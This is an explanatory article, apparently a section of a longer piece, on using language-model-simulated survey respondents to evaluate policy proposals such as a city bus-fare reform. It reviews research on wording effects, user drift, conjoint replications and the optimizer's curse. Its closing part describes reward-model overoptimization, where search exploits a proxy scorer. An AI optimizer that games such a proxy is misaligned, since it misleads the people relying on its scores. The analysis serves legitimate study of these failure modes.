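Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. For instance, real people's intentions rise from 0.705 to 0.720, a change of 0.015, but the paper also gives the change as 0.007, which is probably a regression-adjusted figure. Even compared with the larger human figure, the copies' change in intentions is about seven times too big. The figures for sustainable consumption are consistent, and there the copies overstate the change about eightfold.

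The questionnaire also asked about the participants' existing use of single-use plastic, which a short conversation can't alter. Real people's answers stayed the same after the conversation, but the copies' answers moved by 0.21 on the same scale and the invented people's by 0.17. Doudkin and colleagues suggest that the simulated participants were giving the socially desirable answer.

The researchers also ran a small search of the kind a policy optimizer performs. Before recruiting anyone, they tested seven persuasion strategies on 15,000 synthetic participants and kept the four that did best, taking into account the size of the planned human sample. Most of the chosen strategies had no detectable effect on real people. One exception, a personalised chat that asked people to picture their future selves, slightly raised environmental intentions.

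The ranking of the four strategies also differed between simulated and real participants. For some outcomes the correlation across strategies was about −0.9, so the strategies that worked better in simulation tended to work worse on people. This seems to conflict with Qwen's 0.85 in the framing experiment, but the evidence is weak because the correlation rests on only four points, and the strategies' effects on people differed so little that their order may be mostly chance.

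A large simulated effect isn't necessarily an error, because chatbots can change real people's minds too. In an experiment with 1,523 US respondents, Aldahoul and colleagues instructed some models to argue for one side of a policy issue and let others discuss it naturally. The natural conversations had no detectable effect, but the one-sided ones moved respondents more than 10 percentage points further towards the side the model argued for. In the environmental study, though, simulated people moved a long way when real people given the same treatment hardly moved.

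### When a text changes who is answering

One cause of such errors is that a text can change the person the model is simulating. A persona leaves most facts about its subject open. The retired electrician in the bus example drives everywhere, but his persona doesn't specify whether he has a daughter who takes the bus to work. A real electrician either has such a daughter or doesn't, and the city's text can't change that. A language model fills in the missing facts using everything in the prompt, including the proposal. If the text opens with a grateful passenger, the model may produce answers that fit an electrician whose daughter rides the bus.

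Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, call this user drift. They trace it to the text that models learn from, in which people's traits affect both what they read and what they think. Someone who reads a great deal about strain on public services may already hold strong views on immigration. When the model meets such a passage in a prompt, it produces the answer of a person who would be likely to encounter it. A randomised experiment exists to rule this out, since each person keeps the same traits whichever text they receive. In a simulation the difference between two texts has two parts:

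$$\text{observed effect} = \text{effect on the same people} + \text{effect of a change in who answers}$$

The second part can have either sign, so drift may inflate an effect, shrink it or reverse it.

To detect drift, Lin and colleagues asked simulated people about traits that the wording of the prompt shouldn't affect. In their survey experiment, each persona specified only age and sex. One version of the prompt said that many people believe border security should be a top concern, citing national security and strain on public resources. The other said that immigrants contribute to the economy and fill essential jobs. The main question was how high a priority the government should give to reducing illegal immigration. In separate runs, after the same statement, the simulated person gave their party, ideology, race or citizenship, or answered one of five other political questions. For most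 models, they used 100 personas and 30 runs of each version.

They measured drift with the total variation distance:

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_z \left| P_1(z) - P_0(z) \right|$$

where *P<sub>1</sub>(z)* and *P<sub>0</sub>(z)* are the shares who give answer *z* after each statement. Suppose a persona answers "Democrat" in 50 percent of runs, "Republican" in 30 and "Independent" in 20 after one statement, and in 35, 45 and 20 percent after the other. The distance is half of 0.15 + 0.15 + 0, or 0.15. With only 30 runs it will be somewhat above zero even when nothing has drifted.

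Substantial differences appeared across the six models, with a particularly large one in the small Gemma-3-4B. A real person who has just read about national security might well give terrorism a higher priority, so a shift on that question needn't mean that a different person is answering. The questions on race and citizenship are cleaner tests, because reading about national security wouldn't change either one.

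Lin and colleagues also tried to stop the drift by adding detail to the persona. They asked the simulated person about further traits, picked one of the answers at random and wrote it into the persona for both versions. The result depended on which traits they added. Adding region, income, education and marital status made drift worse in several models before it improved. Religion helped in many cases, and so did questions closely related to the topic, such as whether the person works in an industry that employs many immigrants. The measured effect of the two statements also changed as the first few traits were added and then settled, which suggests that drift had been distorting it.

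Drift distorts simulated answers more when the drifting traits influence those answers too strongly. In Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), *When Synthetic Users Fail*, political leaning explained about 1.5 percent of the variation in real people's confidence in banks and up to 67 percent in simulated answers. Bang and colleagues found that plain personas produced a gap between Democrats and Republicans 1.4 to 2.2 times its real size. Suppose the parties really differ by 30 points on a reform but differ by 55 in the simulation. A phrase that makes 20 percent of the personas answer as Republicans instead of Democrats would then change simulated approval by 11 points without persuading anyone.

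Drift in party can't be the main reason for the exaggerated reactions in the framing experiment, because those personas stated their party and ideology from the start. Other traits could still have drifted, such as whether the person has been a victim of crime. That would fit the success of the richer personas, which left less open by stating the person's position on each issue, but Bang and colleagues didn't test this explanation. The exaggeration may also be partly due to how participants read. Many real participants skim a passage and answer from long-held opinions, whereas a model processes every word immediately before answering.

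### What a sixfold exaggeration would do to the choice of reform

In the invented example of the two bus reforms, the tuned wording raised simulated approval from 48 to 66 percent for the half-fare reform and from 55 to 60 percent for the monthly cap. Suppose the simulator is right about the neutral texts but exaggerates wording effects sixfold, roughly as plain Qwen personas did. Among real residents, the tuned wording would then raise approval from 48 to 51 percent for the half-fare reform and from 55 to about 56 percent for the cap. Residents would prefer the cap whichever descriptions they read, but the optimizer would still choose the half-fare reform because its tuned description had the highest simulated approval.

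This calculation assumes that the simulator exaggerates only the effects of wording. If it exaggerated the difference between the reforms by the same factor, the cap's real lead of 7 points would become 42 points in simulation, and the tuned wording couldn't overturn it. So the risk to the city depends on how strongly simulated respondents react to the fares, income limits and costs themselves.

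## Whether simulated respondents register changes in policy content

Whether a search picks the better reform depends on a ratio. Let *k<sub>w</sub>* be the factor by which a simulator exaggerates wording effects and *k<sub>c</sub>* the factor by which it exaggerates content effects. In the bus example, the monthly cap's real lead is 7 points and the tuned wording really favours the half-fare reform by about 2.2, so the optimizer picks the cap only if

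$$7\,k_c > 2.2\,k_w$$

With wording effects six times too large, content effects must be at least 1.9 times too large for the right reform to win.

### How a conjoint experiment isolates policy content

Political scientists use conjoint experiments to measure the effects of policy content. A respondent sees two packages, each a short list of attributes, picks one, and repeats the task with new packages. The survey software sets each attribute's value at random. For bus fares, the attributes might be the discount (25 or 50 percent), the income limit ($25,000 or $40,000), enrolment (by application form or automatic) and the yearly cost per adult ($20 or $40). Because the values are random, packages with automatic enrolment have, on average, the same discounts, limits and costs as packages with a form. If respondents choose the packages with automatic enrolment more often, the enrolment rule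 is the reason.

The usual summary is the average marginal component effect:

$$\text{AMCE}(a_1, a_0) = \mu(a_1) - \mu(a_0)$$

Here *μ(a)* is the share of packages with feature *a* that respondents chose, averaged over all the other attributes and rival packages. If respondents choose 56 percent of the packages with automatic enrolment and 44 percent of those with a form, the effect is 12 points. The average can hide differences between combinations. For example, automatic enrolment might add 20 points when the discount is large and only 4 when it is small.

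In a conjoint experiment, every policy package uses the same layout and the same phrase for each feature, so no package gains from a warmer description. The experiment therefore shows how simulated respondents react to content when an optimizer cannot tune the text.

### Six published experiments, repeated with simulated respondents

In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) repeated six published conjoint studies with simulated respondents. The studies covered climate migration, global climate agreements, immigration, housing, candidates' sex and women in politics, and some had several versions, making 13 set-ups in all. Each simulated respondent had the demographic traits of one real participant and saw the same pairs of packages. In the immigration study, for instance, a model might play a 35-year-old college-educated Californian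 and choose which of two immigrants to admit, given nine facts about each, such as their profession and how well they spoke English.

The researchers used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Llama. In four of the studies they also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are, for a total of 165 runs.

| What the simulated choices had to match | Pass mark | Result |
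|---|---|---|
| How often each feature appears in chosen packages | Distance below 0.3 and correlation above 0.7 | Passed in all 13 set-ups with all five models |
| Which whole packages people choose | No difference beyond sampling noise | Diverged in 121 of 165 runs (73 percent) |
| Each participant's own choices | Accuracy score (weighted F1) above 0.7 | No run passed; not testable for the housing study |
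| Direction of attribute effects | Same sign for more than 70 percent of features | Usually passed or came close |
| Size of attribute effects | Typical error below 5 points, and more than 70 percent of effects inside the human 95 percent intervals | Error often too large; interval test rarely passed |

The perfect record in the first row is weak evidence, because a simulator that flips a coin can also pass when real respondents are closely divided. If real respondents choose automatic enrolment over the form by 56 to 44, the coin flipper would split 50 to 50. The Hellinger distance between those two results is about 0.04, far below the maximum of 0.3 allowed for a pass. The attribute effects are more informative, because a coin flipper would put all of them near zero.

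The simulated respondents did best in the studies of climate agreements and immigration, where most effects had the right sign and the overall pattern closely followed the human one. The effect sizes were still wrong. Even in the immigration study, where errors were smaller and steadier than in the others, they exceeded the 5-point pass mark. That mark is generous, because 5 points is the median effect in 15 highly cited conjoint experiments, so a simulator could pass with errors as large as a typical effect. In the study of candidates' sex and the American version of the climate migration study, the simulated pattern matched the human one poorly. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) reports similarly mixed results from a survey experiment on perceived accuracy, where several effects had the right direction but their sizes varied from model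 to model.

Errors in estimated effect sizes can change the ranking of policy packages when the errors differ between policy features. For example, a simulator that halves the effect of cost and doubles the effect of enrolment requirements will rank expensive reforms with no paperwork too highly.

The failure on whole packages also matters because a city adopts a package, not a list of average effects. Most set-ups had so many possible packages that few appeared more than a few times, which makes a mismatch hard to detect, so the 44 runs without a clear divergence are weak evidence of a match. In the study of climate agreements, where each package appeared about 12 times on average, all the models diverged.

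Failing to predict individuals can do harm when the optimizer combines features, though it is harmless if the city needs only an average for one draft. Suppose 30 percent of residents would approve any reform with low fares, and 30 percent would approve any reform with simple fares. A reform with both gets 60 percent approval if the two groups don't overlap, but only 30 percent if they are the same people. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested whether simulated people hold realistic combinations of views. They measured how far real Americans' answers to 100 questions lay from those of the nearest simulated person, on a scale where 1 means as close as another sample of real people would be. On the World Values Survey, six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. Drawing each answer at random from the real totals, regardless of the person's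 other answers, scored better, at 1.16. Stronger models and more reasoning brought some scores near or below that method's score.

Hung and colleagues also found that effects within subgroups, such as homeowners or supporters of one party, were less accurate than overall effects. For many features, estimates differed between models by more than sampling error would explain, while changing the temperature made little difference. No model was consistently best, so a city can't avoid the problem by choosing one that did well in another study.

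Some of the agreement may also come from recall, because all six studies are published and their headline findings are probably in the training data. Hung and colleagues therefore treat their aggregate results as an upper bound. A newly drafted bus reform has no published findings for the models to recall. However, the researchers chose affordable models that answer without extended reasoning, and current frontier models may do better.

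### What a changed price suggests about everything else

Some of these errors may arise because changing an amount in the prompt also changes how the model fills in the rest of the situation. Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, studied this with 40 supermarket products. They set each price at 11 levels, from zero to twice the normal price, and asked GPT-4o mini to fill in details that the prompt left open. At higher prices, the model also gave higher values for the price the simulated customer had paid last time, the price of a rival product and the number of days until the product expired.

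These guesses are sensible as descriptions of ordinary shops. Cheap food often is close to its expiry date, and a high price for one brand often goes with high prices for others. In an experiment, however, only the price should change. Gui and Toubia express the difference with the "do" notation from the study of causes:

$$P(\text{buy} \mid \text{price} = p) \neq P(\text{buy} \mid do(\text{price} = p))$$

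The left side is the probability that a customer buys when the price happens to be *p*, with everything that usually accompanies such a price. The right side is the probability that a customer buys when someone sets the price to *p* and changes nothing else. A prompt that only states the price could refer to either. Because the two probabilities differ, no model, however capable, can give both correctly from the same prompt.

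The effect severely distorted simulated demand. Among 991 real Americans, purchases fell steadily as prices rose. Simulated purchases rose at first and then fell, even when a price of zero was excluded. If a low price suggests that the food is stale and a high price suggests that competing products are expensive too, a simulated customer will buy too little at low prices and too much at high ones.

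The same thing could happen with the half-fare reform. Raising the discount from 50 to 75 percent might lead the model to simulate residents of a poorer city, or of one with a large budget surplus. This resembles the user drift that Lin and colleagues found with wording, except that here a real change of policy triggers it. The measured content effect would then mix residents' reaction to the discount with their reaction to a different city.

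Stating the missing details in the prompt only partly solves the problem. Adding demographic traits improved the demand curve but did not fully correct it. When the prompt gave the price of a rival drink, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola if and only if it cost no more than the rival. In another test, the average error in purchase rates was 23 percentage points with 14 demographic traits in the prompt. Adding a score for how freely the person spends money cut the error to 10 points, but adding ten more traits raised it to 20. Gui and Toubia suggest that a model gives undue weight to whatever the prompt mentions.

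One proposed remedy is to tell the model about the experiment. The revised prompt explains that the price is drawn at random from a stated range and that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know about the draw. This lowered the error for every model tested, by between 1 and more than 60 percent. For GPT-4o mini it fell from 53 to 40 points, which is still poor. Always predicting a 50 percent chance of purchase gives an error of at most 50 points, so the original prompt did worse than that. Training the model on real survey answers and using the revised prompt throughout reduced the error to 11 points, compared with 13 for the same training with the ordinary prompt.

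The revised prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert who predicts customers' responses, so some of the gain may come from the new role. The remedy is also poorly suited to a search, because an optimizer chooses the amounts in its later drafts based on how well they scored, and a prompt that called them random would be false.

### Costs, amounts and scope

Approval can't keep rising in proportion to a benefit, because it can't exceed 100 percent. Economists who estimate the value of public goods require only that support fall as the cost rises, and that a larger improvement be worth at least as much as a smaller one it contains. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, used a published survey about water quality in American rivers to apply these tests to six models. Each model acted as an adviser to a household of four and voted yes or no on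 a clean-up paid for by a yearly tax for five years. The tax ranged from $20 to $3,000.

Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first-round answers, including those where a household earning $75,000 would pay $3,000 a year. GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87 percent of the time at that price. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took account of cost for a distant river basin but approved almost any tax for the household's own basin. The two newest models gave far more sensible answers. At $3,000, Claude Sonnet 5 never voted yes and GPT-5.6 Terra did so 8 percent of the time.

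Alexander and Kling used the votes to estimate the yearly tax at which support would fall to half, and compared it with the average that real people were willing to pay. The table covers households with an income of $75,000. Water quality runs from level 1 (natural) to level 6 (extremely degraded), so a guaranteed minimum of level 2 provides all the benefits of a minimum of level 3, and more.

| Improvement | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra | Real people |
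|---|---|---|---|
| One level better, own basin | $1,155 | $1,623 | $316 |
| One level better, distant basin | $462 | $925 | $165 |
| One level better, whole region (about 25 times larger) | $1,463 | $2,066 | $300 |
| At least level 3, own basin | $1,220 | $1,184 | $217 |
| At least level 2, own basin | $1,808 | $3,156 | $492 |

The $3,156 figure is an extrapolation, since it lies above the highest tax in the survey. Both models respond to content in the right direction and, in relative terms, roughly as people do. When the area grows 25-fold, from the local basin to the region, the models' valuations rise only 27 percent. Real people's valuations didn't rise at all, so a simulator whose valuations grew in proportion to the area would match the public less closely.

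Across all nine scenarios, however, the estimated amounts averaged about four times the human ones for Sonnet 5 and about six times for Terra. Such a simulated public would accept costs that real residents reject, so an optimizer could win approval with expensive benefits. At ordinary costs, the price might barely affect simulated approval. The bus budget's $20 per adult equals the lowest tax in the survey, and doubling it would probably make little difference to a voter whose limit is above $1,000. The bias may not be the same everywhere, though. In the transport study by Yan and colleagues, simulated voters disliked taxes more than a conventional model predicted.

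These results come from one survey about one public good, and an adviser may weigh costs differently from a persona who answers for itself. The prompt also listed "No" before "Yes" every time. Alexander and Kling haven't yet tested the reverse order, and a preference for one option or position could explain why the older models ignored the price.

### Answers that follow from party

A simulated respondent can also give the same answer after a policy's content changes because its party already determines that answer. In Bang and colleagues' simulations with plain personas, party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers as among real people, and opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated. The simulated respondents rarely held mixes of views that departed from their party's, although real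 voters often do.

GPT-6.1-Sol, the most capable model, was also the most extreme. It produced the figures of 7.6 and 4.6, and its answers varied less than half as much within each party as real people's did. It answered all of a persona's questions together, while the two open models answered each one separately, which may have made its answers more uniform. Telling a model that real people hold mixed views didn't solve the problem, and neither did adjusting the answers to match real poll totals.

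Suppose a persona supports the half-fare reform because the prompt describes it as a Democrat and the reform helps poorer people. Cutting the discount to a quarter, or doubling the length of the application form, changes neither fact, so the persona's answer may stay the same. Renaming the reform "tax relief for commuters" might change the answer, because the new name suggests a different party. Strong reliance on party could thus weaken content effects and strengthen wording effects. This is an inference from how answers vary between people, because Bang and colleagues didn't vary the policies. A persona that follows its party could also still react to a higher cost.

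Other labels can dominate in the same way. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, simulated Europeans from 30 countries with two small models. When the prompt gave only age and gender, simulated country averages did not correlate with the real ones (the median correlation across questions was −0.03). Naming the country raised the median correlation to 0.52, and adding more personal details did not consistently raise it further. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had models choose hotel rooms for a user. When the prompt described a student travelling as cheaply as possible, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the cheaper room every time, whatever else the rooms offered.

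### Content and wording in the same choices

The hotel experiment also comes closest to measuring content and wording effects on one scale. Each of its 240 choices was between two rooms that differed in price, view, floor, minibar, cancellation terms, use of a smartphone and access to the hotel's club. Reusens and colleagues compared each feature's effect on the choices with the effect of price to work out how much extra the model would pay for that feature. Llama 3.3 70B would pay HK$1,874 for club access, compared with HK$437 for real guests in an earlier study.

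The prompt described the club at greater length than the other features, mentioning breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. When the researchers deleted that clause and kept the club, the club's value fell by HK$1,010 to HK$864. That drop was about twice the value of a harbour view over a city view (HK$511), though less than the value of free cancellation (HK$1,616). A hotel that wanted this model's bookings would gain more from a longer description of its club than from giving the guest a harbour view instead of a city view.

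The clause did add facts, and a reader who had never heard of the club could reasonably value it more after learning about the breakfast. The edit still counts as a change of wording under the test of whether anyone's work would change, because the hotel serves the same breakfast either way. But nobody gave real guests the shorter text, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the drop would also occur with people. The experiment also involved a model shopping for a user, with no personas and no public policy.

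None of these studies tests several policies, each described in several ways, on the same simulated sample. Hung and colleagues varied the packages and kept the phrasing fixed, while Bang and colleagues' framing experiment varied the passages and kept the spending questions fixed. It isn't safe to take *k<sub>w</sub>* from one study and *k<sub>c</sub>* from another, because both factors change with the model and the topic. For the bus reforms, the sixfold figure for wording comes from Qwen, and there is no matching figure for how much Qwen exaggerates or understates the effect of a fare, an income limit or a tax.

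## How search turns shared wording shifts into winning proposals

A policy optimizer's search can select a proposal because the reform is good or because its wording happens to raise simulated approval. Which is more likely depends on how much approval varies from one wording to the next and on whether simulated respondents all react to a phrase in the same direction.

### A shift that all the personas share

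Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, measured both things with simulated shoppers. Each persona read a customer's one-line message, such as "I'd like to buy a pair of sneakers", and answered yes or no to buying the product. The researchers used 50 paraphrases of that message. They describe the answers in log-odds, which means ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a probability *p* of saying yes. Log-odds are 0 at 50 percent, 0.5 at 62 percent and 1 at 73 percent. They have no upper limit, so a model can add several influences together without ever producing a probability above 100 percent:

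$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \ell_i + u_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here *ℓ<sub>i</sub>* is persona *i*'s own leaning, and *u<sub>j</sub>* is the shared wording shift, the amount by which paraphrase *j* moves every persona. The private shift *ε<sub>ij</sub>* is persona *i*'s own reaction to that paraphrase. Both shifts are normally distributed with mean zero. Their combined variance is 1/γ, and ρ is the fraction of it that the personas share.

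Averaging over *N* personas shrinks only the private part:

$$\text{variance of the average shift} = \frac{\rho}{\gamma} + \frac{1-\rho}{\gamma N}$$

For Ministral 14B, an open model from Mistral, Helm and Priebe estimate ρ at 0.45 and γ at 0.40. At these values, the standard deviation of the average shift is 1.12 log-odds with ten personas and 1.06 with a thousand. If the same total variance were all private, it would be 0.05 with a thousand personas.

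The study covered ten models, with 100 personas and 20 answers per persona for each paraphrase. The smallest model answered yes to every question, so ρ could not be estimated for it. For the other nine, ρ ranged from 0.09 to 0.48. These values are probably a little low, because 20 answers give only a rough estimate of a probability and the method counts the sampling noise as private variation.

| Model | Shared fraction ρ | Spread of the shared shift (log-odds) | False differences, sign test | False differences, permutation test |
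|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 0.48 | 0.69 | 54% | 6% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.46 | 1.13 | 65% | 2% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.45 | 1.06 | 59% | 7% |
| Mistral Large | 0.16 | 0.39 | 44% | 5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.20 | 0.39 | 59% | 5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.09 | 0.29 | 35% | 2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.39 | 1.40 | 71% | 3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.41 | 1.60 | 68% | 6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.31 | 0.80 | 56% | 4% |

The spread in the third column is the square root of ρ/γ. The last two columns come from a check with no real difference to detect. Helm and Priebe split the 50 sneaker paraphrases into two halves and treated them as rival messages. They then drew 50 personas and five paraphrases from each half and tested for a difference in popularity, repeating this 200 times.

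The sign test, a standard method, counts how many personas prefer each message. It reports a difference if 33 or more of the 50 prefer the same message, since independent coin flips would rarely be so lopsided. A sound test should raise a false alarm about 5 percent of the time, but across three set-ups with 50 personas, the sign test did so in 31 to 72 percent of cases for the nine usable models. The personas weren't independent, because one appealing paraphrase could sway most of them at once.

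Some of the paraphrases differ slightly in meaning. One is a request for running shoes, another is a request for stylish sneakers, and a third is a question about whether a shop has sneakers available. Part of the measured shift may therefore be a reaction to a different product or situation. All ten models answered in a single word without reasoning, and none of them was a current frontier model.

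### Counting wordings instead of personas

Helm and Priebe's remedy is a permutation test that treats each wording, rather than each persona, as one piece of evidence. The city could pair six descriptions of the half-fare reform with six of the monthly cap and average each pair's difference in approval over all the personas. Suppose the half-fare reform leads by 8, 5, 6 and 2 points in four pairs and trails by 3 and 4 in the other two, for an average lead of 2.3 points. If the two reforms were equally popular, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. Of the 64 ways to assign the six signs, 20 give an average at least this far from zero, so the p-value is 31 percent and the lead could easily be luck. If the half-fare reform had led in all six pairs by the same amounts, only 2 of the 64 assignments would give an average as far from zero, and the p-value would be 3 percent.

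As the table shows, this test kept false alarms near 5 percent. Adding personas improved detection less reliably than adding wordings. When the test compared sneakers with boots using 20 wordings of each, increasing the number of personas from 10 to 50 raised the detection rate from 85 to 100 percent for Ministral 14B but lowered it from 42 to 35 percent for Ministral 3B. Helm and Priebe state a theorem that, with enough personas, the test will detect any real difference, however few wordings there are. The theorem can't be right for a single pair of wordings, because flipping the sign of the pair's difference never changes the size of the average. Even with five pairs, the exact p-value can't fall below 2/32, or 6.25 percent, so a city needs at least six pairs to reach the usual 5 percent threshold.

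The printed equations also assign the same shift to paraphrase *j* of both messages, so it would cancel when the researchers subtract one message's answers from the other's. In the sneaker check, the two messages used different paraphrases, so the shifts differed. In a policy search, a shift likewise cancels only if it affects every reform equally.

The permutation test also can't show whether a city has chosen a good simulator. Helm and Priebe found that simulated respondents preferred sneakers with Ministral 8B and boots with Qwen3 8B, and they advise repeating any finding on several models. The disagreement may be weaker than it looks, because with 50 personas and 20 wordings, the test detected a preference with Qwen3 8B only 7 percent of the time, barely more often than it would if there were no preference.

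### How much of the winner's lead comes from policy content

Suppose the city collects many drafts, each with its own reform and its own wording, and surveys enough personas for the private shifts to average out. On the log-odds scale, a draft's score *s* is the sum of a content part *c* and a wording part *w*, both measured from the average draft:

$$s = c + w$$

If the two parts vary independently and normally, with variances σ<sub>c</sub>² and σ<sub>w</sub>², content's share of the total variance is

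$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

Content's expected share of the winner's lead equals λ too. To see why, split each draft's content into λ*s*, the part that its score predicts, and a remainder *r* = *c* − λ*s*. The covariance of the remainder with the score is σ<sub>c</sub>² − λ(σ<sub>c</sub>² + σ<sub>w</sub>²), which is zero. For normal variables, zero covariance means independence, so choosing the draft with the highest score reveals nothing about its remainder, which still averages zero. It follows that

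$$\mathbb{E}[c_{\text{winner}}] = \lambda \, \mathbb{E}[s_{\text{winner}}]$$

The number of drafts doesn't appear in λ. A longer search raises the winner's expected content and its expected wording advantage in the same proportion.

This example uses an invented content spread of 0.5 log-odds for the reforms and the wording spreads of Ministral 14B and Mistral Large. The table shows results for the best of 20 drafts, with a typical persona who has a 50 percent chance of approving the average draft.

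| | Ministral 14B | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of shared wording shifts | 1.06 | 0.39 |
| Content's share of the winner's lead | 18% | 62% |
| Simulated approval of the winning text | 90% | 77% |
| Simulated approval of the same reform in average wording | 60% | 68% |

These wording spreads come from messages about shoes, so the example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't estimate its size for public policy. An optimizer's texts vary more than paraphrases do, which would increase the wording spread. A menu of very different reforms or a simulator that exaggerates content effects would increase the content spread.

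Even in the Ministral column, the search finds a reform that 60 percent would approve of in average wording, compared with 50 percent for a draft picked at random. A search based on content alone would have reached 72 percent. The 90 percent figure greatly overstates support for the reform itself.

Independence between content and wording is a strong assumption. Reforms with many real benefits may be easier to describe attractively, in which case content's share is higher than λ. But a drafting model may instead write its most flattering text for the reforms with the worst content, because those meet the most objections. With the Ministral spreads, a correlation of −0.47 between content and wording would reduce the expected gain in content to zero. A stronger negative correlation would make the search pick reforms that are worse than average.

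### Equal and unequal search

The variance share describes how much of a lead is real, but a city mainly wants to choose the right reform. Suppose residents favour the monthly cap over the half-fare reform by 0.5 log-odds when both have average wording, and the wording of each has a spread of 1.06. If the optimizer tries one wording of each, the cap wins with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.5}{1.06\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.63$$

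where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other rows of the table use the best score among several independent wordings.

| Wordings tried for the cap | Wordings tried for the half-fare reform | Chance that the cap wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 63% |
| 20 | 20 | 74% |
| 1 | 2 | 47% |
| 1 | 5 | 28% |
| 1 | 20 | 11% |
| 20 | 1 | 98% |

Searching equally hard for the best wording of each reform improves the choice between them. Picking the best of 20 wordings adds about 2.0 log-odds to each reform's approval, so the gains cancel. The best of 20 also varies less than a single wording, with a spread of about 0.56 instead of 1.06, so luck is less likely to decide which reform wins. An optimizer can therefore greatly inflate every approval figure and still choose better than one that doesn't tune wording, which is an objection to the argument that optimizing against simulated respondents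 must reward wording over policy.

Even a slightly unequal search can do harm. One extra wording makes the half-fare reform the slight favourite, although residents prefer the cap. The search loop for the bus fares would often be unequal, because it rewrites the drafts that are already ahead. Suppose the city scores one wording of each reform and then tries 19 more for the leader only. The leader's best score can't fall, so whichever reform led at the start will win. The cap still has only a 63 percent chance of winning, and the later surveys only raise the winner's approval figure.

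Equal search effort can still favor one policy if it is easier to word persuasively, as the half-fare reform was in the invented two-by-two table. Suppose the spread across wordings is 0.39 for the cap and 1.06 for the half-fare reform, with the same gap in content. The cap wins 67 percent of the time with one wording each, but about 9 percent of the time with the best of 20 each, because the half-fare reform gains far more from the search.

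*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for best-of-*n* selection. If the size of a score's error depends on the option's true quality, then as *n* grows the winner's quality approaches that of the options with the largest error spread, however bad they are. When the worst options have the largest errors, a long search can do worse than choosing at random. This happened in simulations with artificial data even when the errors were normally distributed. One failing case had a rank accuracy of 0.83, so a long search can fail even when the scorer orders most pairs of options correctly. Wording might well change scores more for reforms with vague benefits and complicated costs than for simple ones, but no published experiment has measured how much scores vary with wording for each policy.

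### The optimizer's curse

In a decision-analysis paper, *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that when someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that estimate will be too high on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With 30 such options, it would average about 2.

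Real differences between options reduce the disappointment, but the original paper overstated how quickly because of an error in its simulation. According to Smith and Winkler's correction (2007), when the true values lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22, and the chance of picking the best option is 73 percent. At two standard deviations, the figures are 0.21 and 92 percent.

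The optimizer can therefore make the best available choice and still overestimate its value. A statistics blog post with the same title, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), makes this point and describes the curse as the overestimate, not a bad decision. This is what happens in the bus example with equal search. In the cases with unequal search or unequal packaging, the optimizer also makes the wrong choice.

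Both the blog's author and Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian estimates, which pull a noisy result towards the average. For the bus drafts, this means multiplying each lead by its content share. If every draft has the same share, the corrected leads are smaller but their order stays the same, whereas different shares can change the order. Suppose a half-fare draft leads the average by 1.5 log-odds with a share of 18 percent, and a cap draft leads by 0.8 with a share of 62 percent. The corrected leads are 0.27 and 0.50, so the cap draft moves ahead. The city would first need to know the spreads, which it can estimate only by scoring several wordings of each reform. Repeating the winner's survey would not help, because the same text produces the same shared wording shift in every new sample.

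### What happened when researchers over-optimized reward models

Under the normal model, more search always improves content a little. Experiments with reward models, which learn from human comparisons to score a language model's answers, showed that more search can also make the true result worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, searched for answers that the small models scored highly, and checked those answers with the large one.

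The large model's score first rose with more search and then fell. For best-of-*n* selection, Gao and colleagues fitted the curve

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

where *R* is the gain in the true score, *d* measures how far selection has moved from the original model's typical answers, and α and β depend on the small reward model. The curve peaks at *d* = α/2β, and the entire gain has gone at twice that distance. If 20 candidates were the ideal number, for example, selecting from nearly 10,000 would be no better than taking the first answer. The researchers chose this formula from data on up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

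One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten candidate answers, a small reward model scored "A sponge" highest. Among 100, the winner was a sentence about a tornado, which scored higher than "A sponge" on the small model but much lower on the large one. Results for a single question don't follow the average curve closely, though, and the winner among 30,000 candidates, a description of a pothole, had the best true score in the series.

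Gao and colleagues also prove the variance-share result, but they point out that it can't explain the decline, because under that rule the expected true score always rises with the measured one. They think the main cause is that a long search reaches texts unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, a reward model trained on examples where longer answers were better may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Simulated respondents might likewise approve of a text that lists many beneficiaries and reassurances, because descriptions of popular policies often contain a few.

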